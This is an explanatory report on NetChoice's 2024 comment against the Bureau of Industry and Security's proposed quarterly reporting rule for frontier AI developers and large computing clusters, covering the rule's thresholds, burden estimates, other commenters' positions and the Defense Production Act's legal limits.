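# NetChoice's comment against the Commerce Department's proposed AI reporting rule

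## What the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024

In October 2024, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected to a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the US Commerce Department every quarter. NetChoice argued that the rule exceeded the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for the national defense, and that it burdened innovation. The rule never became final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of January 20, 2025 rescinded the earlier order behind the rule. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, had no section on AI reporting. This report outlines NetChoice's two objections without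 the full text of its comment.

### From executive order to survey to rule

The proposal began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting requirements under the DPA. One applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a broadly capable AI model that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about their training activities and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing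 to find a model's dangerous capabilities and flaws.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its planned guidance on red-teaming, companies would have had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

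The other duty would apply to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of networked machines that can train advanced models. They would have to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Commerce met the 90-day deadline by using an existing tool, the industrial base survey, which is a mandatory questionnaire to companies about their industry's capacity to support national defense. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent one to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

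The written announcement that followed was vaguer. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet dated January 29, White House officials wrote that agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report vital information, but they did not mention a survey. After BIS described the survey in its September proposal, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the fact sheet had apparently referred to it.

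The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a standing rule because a single questionnaire could not supply information on an ongoing basis. It announced the draft on September 9, 2024, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, where it called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey". The Federal Register published the full text two days later (volume 89, page 73612). The rule would add one section, 702.7, to BIS's existing regulations on industrial base surveys. Companies that had completed the January survey would report only what had changed since.

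### Who would have had to report

BIS defined a "covered U.S. person" broadly, as any citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The definition of a company extended to universities and research centers. Size thresholds kept the number of reporters small, because a covered person had to report only for two "applicable activities": conducting a training run above a certain number of computational operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above certain speed and networking limits.

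Biden had set interim thresholds in the order and told Commerce to update them. BIS kept some and changed others:

| Condition | Biden's interim threshold, October 2023 | BIS's proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Run using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
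| Cluster's networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster's location | All machines in a single datacenter | No such condition |

Raising the networking speed in the cluster definition narrows it by excluding slower clusters, while dropping the single-datacenter condition could widen it to include machines spread over several buildings. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) attributes the technical thresholds to the 2023 order. That is correct for the training threshold but not for the network speed.

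BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It measured a cluster's peak speed "without sparsity", excluding the higher rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros. "Training" included fine-tuning as well as the first long run. Although BIS meant the rule for dual-use foundation models, the proposal required companies to notify it of any AI training run of the stated size, even if they thought the model harmless.

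A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 11.6 days to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds). This assumes the cluster always runs at its theoretical maximum speed, which real training runs do not sustain. At half that speed, the same run would take about 23 days.

A smaller cluster running at 10¹⁹ operations per second can also reach 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days at full speed. A developer could therefore have to report a training run without controlling a reportable cluster. Companies that only rent out machines could also have to report their clusters.

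When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that complying would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It wrote that the training threshold was then higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

### One training run, from first notice to last answer

Suppose the rule is in force and a company plans to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on August 1. It rents a cluster with a peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second. The rule would cover the training run but not the cluster, because BIS set the cluster threshold at "greater than" 10²⁰. If the machines average half their peak, the run takes four million seconds, or about 46 days, and ends in mid-September.

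The company's first notice is due on April 15. BIS set four notice dates a year (April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15), and each notice had to cover the next six months, so the April notice covers everything planned up to October 15. The company sends it by email. BIS then replies with questions, but it set itself no deadline for sending them. If they arrive on April 25, the company has 30 calendar days to answer, until May 25.

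If BIS tells the company on June 2 that its answer is incomplete, the company would have 14 days, until June 16, to submit a corrected version. BIS could keep returning incomplete versions on the same terms. If BIS asks the company on June 20 to clarify its answers, the company would have seven days, until June 27, but could request an extension of this deadline.

All this happens before training starts, when there is no finished model to red-team. The company gives notice of the same run again on July 15, two weeks before it begins, and reports it once more on October 15, as an activity of the quarter just ended. The department sends questions after each notice. If the October questions arrive on October 25, the company's answers are due by November 24 and can now include tests of the trained model. If the department then asks a clarifying question on December 1, the last answer would be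 due on December 8, nearly eight months after the first notice.

If the company plans no other activity of that size, it must still confirm that on each of the next seven notice dates, from January 15 of the following year to July 15 of the year after that. It can then stop until it has a new activity to report.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) called the proposal a "dry, common-sense, procedural measure" that required little more of developers than an email or two every few months. That is a fair description of the notices, but most of the rule's burden lay in the questions, and BIS left their extent largely open.

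### What BIS could ask, and what happened to those who did not answer

BIS committed to asking about four topics. Three repeat Biden's list: training activities and their protection, ownership and security of the model weights, and red-teaming results and any steps taken to improve on them. The fourth was a catch-all for "other information" on the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security. BIS's notice listed all four as ordered by Biden in section 4.2(a)(i), but that part of the order contains only the first three.

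BIS wrote that its questions "must address, but may not be limited to" these four topics. Bullock read the phrase as giving the agency "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities", and the wording supports his reading. BIS would also have needed the phrase to ask about a cluster's location and computing power, which Biden had expressly told Commerce to collect, because none of the four topics covers them.

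The survey regulations already contained some limits. According to the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes for companies receiving its surveys, the agency must establish a survey's scope and purpose before sending it, and the purpose must fit the agency's authority under the DPA. The agency also may not ask for data that it can already get from an authoritative source. The protection these limits offered would depend on how far the agency's authority extends under section 705, the DPA provision that lets the president obtain information needed to enforce or administer the Act.

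The penalties came from the same regulations, since BIS wrote none into the new section. BIS can subpoena a company that does not answer a survey or other request for information. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance. Willful failure to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. These provisions cover failure to answer a request, and BIS did not say what would happen if a company never sent the first notice and so never received any questions.

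BIS promised to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential. Existing regulations prohibit anyone from publishing or disclosing such information unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully broke that prohibition would face the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refused to answer.

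### Why BIS said it needed the information

The White House had explained the January survey in terms of public safety. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". In September, BIS instead based its case on the needs of the defense industry, as one would expect from an agency relying on a defense statute.

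BIS argued that manufacturers already put AI models into aircraft, tanks and missile launchers to improve their handling and accuracy, into satellites and radar to filter out noise, and into software that detects cyberattacks. Dual-use foundation models could make all of these more capable. Other countries were working to build such models into their own defenses, so American defense manufacturers would have to do the same to stay competitive, and the government had to be ready to ensure that they could. BIS used this reasoning to justify its need for each kind of information.

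The Commerce Department wanted to know how many companies were developing the AI models covered by the rule, or had the hardware to do so, to judge whether the government should stimulate development or support particular types of model. It wanted safety and reliability tests because a model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon or vehicle can kill people, and the government could not use such a model where the margin for error is small. Security measures mattered because a hostile actor might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on.

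BIS's last reason was the closest to Buchanan's. Foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, so BIS wanted to know what dangerous capabilities developers had found. It could then decide whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter those capabilities, or whether the models needed better safeguards against theft and misuse.

The continuous reporting schedule is the hardest item to fit into this scheme, because BIS's surveys had usually studied an industry at a single point in time. BIS responded that the technology would drive advances across many defense-related industries, so policymakers needed an "ongoing assessment" with current information.

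### The call for comments

A proposed rule is a draft with no legal force. An agency publishes it so that anyone can send in written views, called public comments, before the agency decides. The agency must consider the comments, and if it issues a final rule, it must respond to the significant points and explain its choices. It does not have to agree with the comments, even if most of them take the same side. The Bureau of Industry and Security went from a proposed to a final rule in 2015 with its regulations on industrial base surveys.

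BIS gave the public 30 days, until October 11, 2024, to comment on the AI rule. It asked in particular about the quarterly reporting schedule, including other ways to get timely reports, and whether its technical thresholds for training runs and clusters were right. It also asked how it should collect and store the answers, which it acknowledged were "extremely sensitive".

In all three questions, BIS assumed there would be a mandatory reporting system. But it also invited comment on every other aspect of the proposal, so NetChoice could dispute the agency's authority to create the system at all.

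## NetChoice's objection that reporting would burden innovation

NetChoice described its views on AI regulation in two filings earlier in 2024, both on other proposals. The filings show its general position, but not how it argued in its October comment that the reporting rule would burden innovation.

### Whom NetChoice represents

NetChoice, an association founded in 2001, is best known for suing states over their internet laws. In *About Us*, it credits the internet's success to "light-touch regulation". On November 1, 2024, three weeks after the comment period closed, its general counsel named 37 members in a sworn statement for one of its lawsuits, *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland in Support of Motion for Second Preliminary Injunction* (Cleland, 2024). The list included Amazon, Google, Meta, X, Netflix, Airbnb, Etsy and Lyft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. OpenAI had joined by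 January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name the companies it expected to cover, but its announcement described them as "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". Three NetChoice members clearly fit that description. Amazon and Google rent out computing power on a very large scale, and Google and Meta train large general-purpose models. X is a harder case because its owner, Elon Musk, also ran the AI developer xAI, which was then a separate company and which Cleland did not list. Most of the other members sell goods, rides or places to stay, and had no obvious reason to build a cluster near the threshold. Even Amazon, Google and Meta may have been below the thresholds in September 2024, since BIS thought there might be no companies above them.

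NetChoice was therefore commenting on a rule that would not have applied to most of its members. Its objections also cannot be read as the position of Google or Meta, because NetChoice (2024) wrote in a footnote to its April filing that its views "do not necessarily represent the views of its members".

### What NetChoice had argued earlier in 2024

That filing, dated April 22, concerned a different Commerce proposal, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. NetChoice warned that technical conditions and reporting requirements for large models risked a "chilling effect", and wrote that the country did not need an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before companies can sell them, and NetChoice feared that upfront criteria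 for AI models would become an approval process in practice. It wanted cloud companies to report known or suspected malicious activity instead, whether or not the activity involved AI.

The comparison with the FDA does not fit the rule that BIS proposed in September, because BIS would have had no power to approve or stop a training run, and a company could have started one without waiting for BIS's questions. The rule could still discourage some work, since a developer that must describe its plans to the government every quarter may avoid projects that would be awkward to explain. NetChoice offered little evidence for such an effect in April. It gave no figures to support its claim that criteria for large models would discourage investment, and cited only a 2018 law journal article on "soft law" for emerging technologies. It also claimed that existing law already dealt with AI's harms, citing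 Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms", which argues for creating such an agency.

NetChoice also devoted one of the filing's four parts to the government's reliance on Microsoft, which competes with Amazon and Google in cloud computing. The group urged the government to diversify its suppliers, a change some of the group's members stood to gain from.

On September 9, 2024, the day BIS announced its own proposal, NetChoice commented on draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on preventing the misuse of AI models. One of NIST's recommendations was that developers stop work on a model that showed significant misuse risk. NetChoice (2024) replied that AI was already heavily regulated, since an AI product must obey the same laws as any other product in its field, such as those on medical privacy, credit and student records. It also argued that NIST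 had no authority to issue what amounted to regulation. The guidelines were voluntary, but NetChoice expected federal purchasers, state governments, courts and insurers to treat them as mandatory. In a summary of the filing, NetChoice (2024) added that Congress, not executive agencies, should act where AI caused "genuine, novel harms".

The argument from existing law would be weak against the BIS proposal. The laws NetChoice listed mostly govern how people use AI, such as to decide on a loan. None of them requires a developer to tell the government about a planned training run or the results of its red-teaming, which is what BIS wanted to know.

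In the same September filing, NetChoice attacked Executive Order 14110 itself, claiming that its broad measures would keep new companies out of the market and concentrate power in "a few large tech giants". But the reporting thresholds exempted small developers and placed the work on the largest. Small developers could lose that exemption if the thresholds stayed fixed while computing became cheaper.

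### How much work the reports would have taken

BIS's only figure for the burden was an estimate of 5,000 hours a year. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS applied it to "all new respondents" but did not explain whether companies that had answered the January survey counted as new. It did not break the total down by task or convert it into dollars. BIS planned to collect the answers under its existing approval for other industrial surveys, and thought the extra hours too few to require changing that approval's burden estimate.

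If 15 companies had to report, the most that BIS expected, the 5,000 hours would average 333 hours per company each year, or about 83 per quarter. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. If only one company had to report, it would bear all 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for two and a half full-time employees.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, misread BIS as predicting "a maximum of 333 hours" per company, when 333 is the lowest average that BIS's numbers allow. Individual companies could spend more or less than the average, and the average would be higher if there were fewer companies.

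The Chamber's main complaint, based on a survey of its members, was that the total was too low. It pointed out that a company would have to coordinate the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customer demand and handle its legal affairs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), also thought the work would take considerably longer. All three represent companies with an interest in lighter reporting, and none offered its own figure. Still, their criticism is plausible. Eighty-three hours is about two weeks of one person's time, which is not much for describing a training run, its security and its test results, and then answering follow-up questions.

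By a rough calculation, a year of reports would add about 0.05 percent to the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, or about 0.5 percent if BIS had underestimated the hours tenfold. If staff time costs $200 an hour, BIS's whole estimate comes to $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run would need about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

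On these assumptions, the cost of the paperwork would not have stopped anyone from training a large model. A better argument is that the rule would have taken up the time of the few engineers who understand a model's security and dangerous capabilities. They would have had to help meet BIS's deadlines of 30, 14 and seven days whenever its letters arrived, even if they were busy with other work.

The burden also depended on whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, which BIS left unclear. All three associations asked about this. The draft regulation applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests a single event. But in its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that companies would file every quarter for as long as they met the reporting requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed. A cluster in service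 for four years could therefore require one detailed report or as many as 16. CCIA proposed that companies only confirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation, which would have removed most of the repetition with little downside for BIS.

### Costs that the hours leave out

The estimate covers the time needed to prepare answers but not the risk of handing over trade secrets, which may worry a developer more. A thief could use even the first notice, which would reveal that a company planned a very large training run within six months, as well as the later answers, which would describe how the company guarded its model weights.

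BIS had promised confidentiality under existing law, but it asked companies to send their notices by email. SIIA objected that even encrypted attachments are unsafe if the sender emails the password separately and an intruder gets into the inbox. It suggested an online portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. The objection is strongest for the notices, since BIS had not yet decided how companies would send the more detailed answers. All three associations also asked BIS to make clear that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records.

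BIS could also ask about matters outside its listed topics, which added a burden nobody could estimate in advance. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only what it needed for national defense, and warned that too much data would overwhelm the agency as well. CCIA asked for a standard questionnaire, written in open consultation with industry. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked for "standardized" questions limited to national security concerns. It also wanted BIS to use the answers only to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Granting these requests would have addressed much of the uncertainty without removing the duty to report.

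Standard questions might miss some safeguards, though, because developers often build them into the finished application as well as the model. SIIA's comment therefore asked for room for open-ended explanations. The association also expected BIS to revise its questions as tests of dangerous capabilities improved, which would make the questionnaire more work to answer but keep it from going out of date.

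#### Thresholds and cheaper computing

BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow as AI technology advanced. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $139 million training run in the earlier example would cost about $17 million after six years. That would still be a large sum for a company BIS would have classed as small (annual revenue of at most $47 million), but many medium-sized companies could afford it. BIS wrote that the Secretary of Commerce would update the thresholds over time, which "may limit" the number of additional companies, but it did not commit to raising them on any schedule. SIIA's concern for start-ups was therefore premature in 2024 but reasonable over a longer period.

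The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that studies data policy, made a different criticism in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It accepted that information about the industry would help the government, but called computing power a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a lot of it may be harmless, while a more efficient model below the threshold may be dangerous. The center wanted thresholds based on performance and recommended the approach in NIST's draft guidelines, which NetChoice had urged NIST to reject a month earlier.

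The center is right that computing power is an imperfect proxy, but its alternative, a performance threshold, would not work for advance notice. A company can calculate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, but can't measure the model's performance until the model exists. At most, the Commerce Department could use a performance threshold to decide which finished models deserved detailed questions.

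Counting operations also requires an agreed method, because without one, two companies could perform the same training run and disagree on whether they had to report it. CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to draw on the principles for measuring training computation proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. CCIA also asked for a list of activities that did not count as training.

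#### Openly released models

The Center for Data Innovation was the only one of these critics to discuss open-source AI at length, where developers publish a model for others to download and modify. It argued that BIS's questions about ownership would be hard to answer for collaborative projects, which often have no clear owner, and that reporting duties would discourage informal contributors.

The training threshold addresses part of this objection, since a volunteer who adapted a published model on a few machines would have fallen far below it. Any organization that could pay for a training run large enough to reach the threshold could also say who was in charge of the run. However, BIS's question about protecting weights is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, and BIS did not explain how the developer of such a model should answer.

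### How far other commenters agreed

Commenters disagreed about the details more than about the principle. Their main requests were:

| Commenter | Main changes requested |
|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual reports; clearer guidance |
| CCIA | Reports once or twice a year; 60 days to answer questions |
| SIIA | Reports once or twice a year; fewer data points; secure submission |
| Anthropic | Reports twice a year; more time to answer; adjusted definitions; secure handling |
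| OpenAI | Standardized questions; limits on how BIS uses the answers |
| Center for Data Innovation | Performance thresholds; adjustments for open-source models |
| Future of Life Institute | More information, and faster notice of unexpected capabilities |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, thought BIS had asked for too little. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), it proposed that companies report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovery, because a quarterly schedule could leave BIS unaware for months. The institute also wanted the raw data from red-teaming, since averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result, and anonymized profiles of the testers, so BIS could judge their expertise and conflicts of interest. Its other proposals included a confidential channel for employees and a national registry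 of large collections of AI chips. Most of these proposals would have increased the burden that the business associations wanted to reduce.

Other advocacy groups also favored the rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the requirements and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth organization Encode Justice, also supported the rule. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary way for company staff and outsiders to report to BIS, similar to the Future of Life Institute's employee channel.

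Many businesses complained about the burden, but few demanded that BIS drop the rule. Even CCIA, which had fought state internet laws in court alongside NetChoice, told BIS that it understood and appreciated the agency's efforts and offered its comments in support of them. Bullock found that none of the leading AI developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. He thought this unsurprising because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. A company that has made such a promise also has less to lose from a rule that binds its competitors.

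Anthropic's and OpenAI's restraint is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because BIS's questions assumed that reporting would be mandatory, and a company that dislikes a rule may still think it wiser to ask for changes the agency might grant. Neither company was a NetChoice member at the time, so their comments do not show whether Amazon, Google or Meta shared the association's opposition.

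## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the rule

NetChoice also objected that the rule exceeded the DPA. A federal agency can impose duties on companies only if Congress has given it that power, directly or through the president. BIS claimed the power under section 705 of the Act. It wrote in the Federal Register that the president had delegated his authority to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 (2012), and that the department had delegated it to BIS. SIIA (2024) acknowledged this delegation, though it objected to quarterly reports. The dispute was over how much information section 705 lets the government demand, and for what purpose.

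Most of the detailed criticism concerned Biden's order, not the rule. Some of it came before September 2024, when BIS first explained at length why it needed the information for the defense industry.

### The text of section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is headed "Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel" in the U.S. Code. It lets the president obtain information from any person, and "require such reports and the keeping of such records", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may do this when he judges it "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003, Congress added a sentence confirming that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

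The words "in his discretion" give the president broad latitude, but the information must still help him enforce or administer the Act. The Act's main powers are in three titles. Title I lets the president prioritize government contracts, Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains various provisions, including section 705 and the power to block foreign takeovers.

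In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) called section 705 "clearly written" and the authority it gives "strong". Baker is a former federal judge and wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He suggested that the government could use the section to track AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected "challenge and controversy" if it did, because many AI companies had never been part of the defense industry.

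Mehra (2025), a critic of the order, conceded part of this in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705, taken alone, would give the president "significant discretion" to require reports from AI developers. But she argued that he may use this discretion only for the Act's own purposes, which she summarized as ensuring the supply of goods and services critical to national defense.

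### What counts as national defense

The Act defines "national defense" in two sentences, and BIS quoted only the first. That sentence covers programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The second adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The Act defines critical infrastructure to include computer systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, including the economy and public health or safety.

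The Act's original 1950 definition of "national defense" covered only military and atomic energy operations, according to Mehra. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. In the 2003 law, Congress also confirmed the power to conduct industry studies, and so endorsed BIS's surveys.

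Bullock relied on this wider definition in his reply to the critics. BIS relied on it less, although it mentioned in its notice that AI improves the software protecting important infrastructure. The omission could have mattered in court, because judges assess a rule on the reasons the agency gave when issuing it. BIS could still have added the second sentence to a final rule.

Mehra concluded that advanced AI models were not themselves critical infrastructure, because presidents had used the Act to deal with shortages and other tangible needs. The definition of critical infrastructure expressly includes "cyber-based" systems, so being software does not exclude a model. But few models still in training in 2024 were so vital that the country could not do without them. It is easier to argue that the government needed to know about models that could help someone attack a power grid or a hospital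 network, since protecting such systems is part of national defense under the Act.

### Emergencies and production

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the Act was an emergency power and that there was no emergency. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that AI had been developing for decades and that the United States already led the field. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, applied the same argument to the proposed rule, calling it "an inappropriate use of emergency powers" and asking BIS to withdraw it.

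The argument that the Act applies only in emergencies is legally weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and it applies for as long as the Act is in force and for two years afterward. Mehra herself quotes a provision on meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Baker reports that the Defense Department gives priority to about 300,000 contracts a year under the Act, which it could not do if the Act applied only in emergencies.

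Baker and Bullock both recall that President George H.W. Bush expressed a similar worry when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992. Bush cautioned that using section 705 in peacetime "would intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His statement is a reason for presidents to use the power sparingly, but it does not show that they lack it. He signed the law despite his worry, and Congress expressly approved industry studies 11 years later.

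Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), two of the foundation's staff, had made a broader complaint to another House subcommittee in March 2024. They wrote in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act* that the Act "lacks checks and balances" and that presidents had abused it for purposes unrelated to defense. If the Act has too few limits, Congress has good reason to amend it, but a court would have to apply the law as it stands.

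The claim that the Act concerns production is more serious, because it bears on what "administration" of the Act means. Twenty state attorneys general made this argument to the Commerce Department in February 2024. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the president may order the production of materials for military defense but may not supervise the development of an emerging technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also took this view in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said that Biden's order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by using a law meant to encourage production to curtail innovation.

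Bullock answered that presidents of both parties had used the Act for decades for purposes not directly related to defense production. They had used it to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese investors from buying stakes in American semiconductor companies. Tucker (2024) told the subcommittee that received Schmidt and Kimbrell's letter that the civilian economy, especially energy, had been a central concern of the Act from the beginning.

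These examples show that the Act is not purely military. They are less helpful for interpreting section 705, because presidents relied on other provisions with their own conditions. According to Baker, the California orders used an energy-specific part of Title I that requires three presidential findings, and the review of foreign takeovers has its own section in Title VII.

A simpler answer to the production argument is that the government has to know what an industry can supply before it can decide whether to prioritize contracts or subsidize factories. The 2003 sentence lets it find out without first showing a shortage. Chilson acknowledged that officials commonly use section 705 surveys to decide where to spend Title III money, but he objected that Biden's order mentioned no threat to the industrial base and that AI was not in short supply. BIS addressed the first objection in September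 by linking each type of information to the needs of defense manufacturers. The second objection would rule out surveying any healthy industry, but section 705 contains no such limit.

### One-off surveys and standing reports

Before 2024, BIS had mostly used section 705 to study one industry at a time. Baker lists assessments of rare earth elements, the C-17 military transport plane, underwater acoustics, satellite imagery and, in 1994, artificial intelligence. The surveys can be intrusive, with questions about a company's research, suppliers, customers, finances and business strategy. But they attracted little opposition, and when BIS invited comments on its survey regulations in 2015, it received only two.

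The AI rule had no end date. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo from Bullock's institute, LawAI, generally defended the government's authority and dismissed the arguments about emergencies and production as "legally dubious". However, it called indefinite reporting unusual, because earlier surveys had been "snapshots" of an industry, and it described Biden's peacetime use of section 705 as "aggressive" by historical standards.

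In October, Bullock replied that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from being continuous. The Act's wording supports him, because a power to require reports and record-keeping by regulation naturally covers ongoing duties. Congress also wrote in 2003 that the authority "includes" industry studies, which suggests that it isn't limited to them.

The government once used section 705 to help regulate companies, as well as to study them. In 1953, Congress added a paragraph to the section to protect information that the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War, had obtained "under this section". But the Act then contained a power to control prices, which expired in 1953, and it has never contained a power to regulate the safety of AI. This precedent would therefore help BIS only if its reports served one of the Act's remaining powers.

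The rule was more vulnerable to a requirement that neither Chilson nor Mehra discussed, which is that an inquiry's "scope and purpose" be defined in advance. The requirement appears in BIS's survey regulations but comes from section 705 itself. It is easy to meet for a questionnaire about the suppliers of one aircraft, but harder for a permanent system in which BIS could ask about matters outside its listed topics. Bullock wrote that the information BIS requested, and the purposes it used that information for, might change as AI advanced. This flexibility would have made the rule more useful but harder to reconcile with the requirement. BIS might have solved the problem by defining a scope and purpose for each new set of questions.

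### Safety testing and defense supply

Chilson and Mehra argued that Biden's real concern was the safety of AI in general. Chilson pointed to passages in the order about fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and wrote that these were matters for ordinary legislation. Mehra thought the reports would do more to inform future regulation than to help produce or protect anything the military needed.

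Those passages come mainly from the order's general opening sections. BIS based its argument on defense needs instead, and Bullock thought information about frontier models might matter more to military preparedness than the critics expected. Mehra published her paper four months after BIS gave these reasons, but she argued only against the order.

Mehra also described an order she would consider lawful. It would need a concrete connection to defense capabilities, a focus on specific threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. She thought courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also accept a requirement that developers train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks, which demands more of them than reporting does.

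Much of what BIS wanted looks permissible under Mehra's own test. Questions about how a company protected its model weights from foreign spies, or whether its model could help make biological weapons, concern identifiable threats to national security. The open-ended request for "other information" on safety and reliability is harder to justify because it could cover faults unrelated to defense. A court could have objected to that part of the rule without rejecting mandatory reporting altogether.

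Some critics described a broader power than BIS claimed. At the March hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the order made companies submit to "government-run red teaming". BIS, however, proposed to collect the results of tests that companies had run themselves.

A requirement to submit models for government testing would raise a different legal question. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the DPA was an unlikely basis for a mandatory federal review of models before their release. They described Title VII as meant mainly to help administer the Act, but accepted that it lets the government gather information from companies. Their argument is therefore stronger against requiring access to a model than against requiring reports about one.

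### The major questions doctrine

Mehra's most general argument was that a power this significant needed clearer words from Congress. She relied on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under this doctrine, when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, especially one with little precedent, courts look for clear authorization and may not accept broad language. The Court has used this approach to strike down a national eviction moratorium and the cancellation of student debt, among other policies.

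*Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025) raises the same concern about the DPA as a whole. Ward, a Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, warned that the Act's wording is as broad as the language the Court had recently found insufficient. But his example was a president ordering large defense contractors to prioritize some weapons over others, at great cost to the companies.

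By the earlier calculation, the reporting rule's paperwork would have cost about $1 million a year, one fifty-thousandth of the roughly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case. Ward notes that the student debt program would have cost between $469 billion and $519 billion, about ten times as much as the sum in the eviction case. Mehra gave no cost figures of her own, though she argued that reporting could also delay products and put American companies at a disadvantage.

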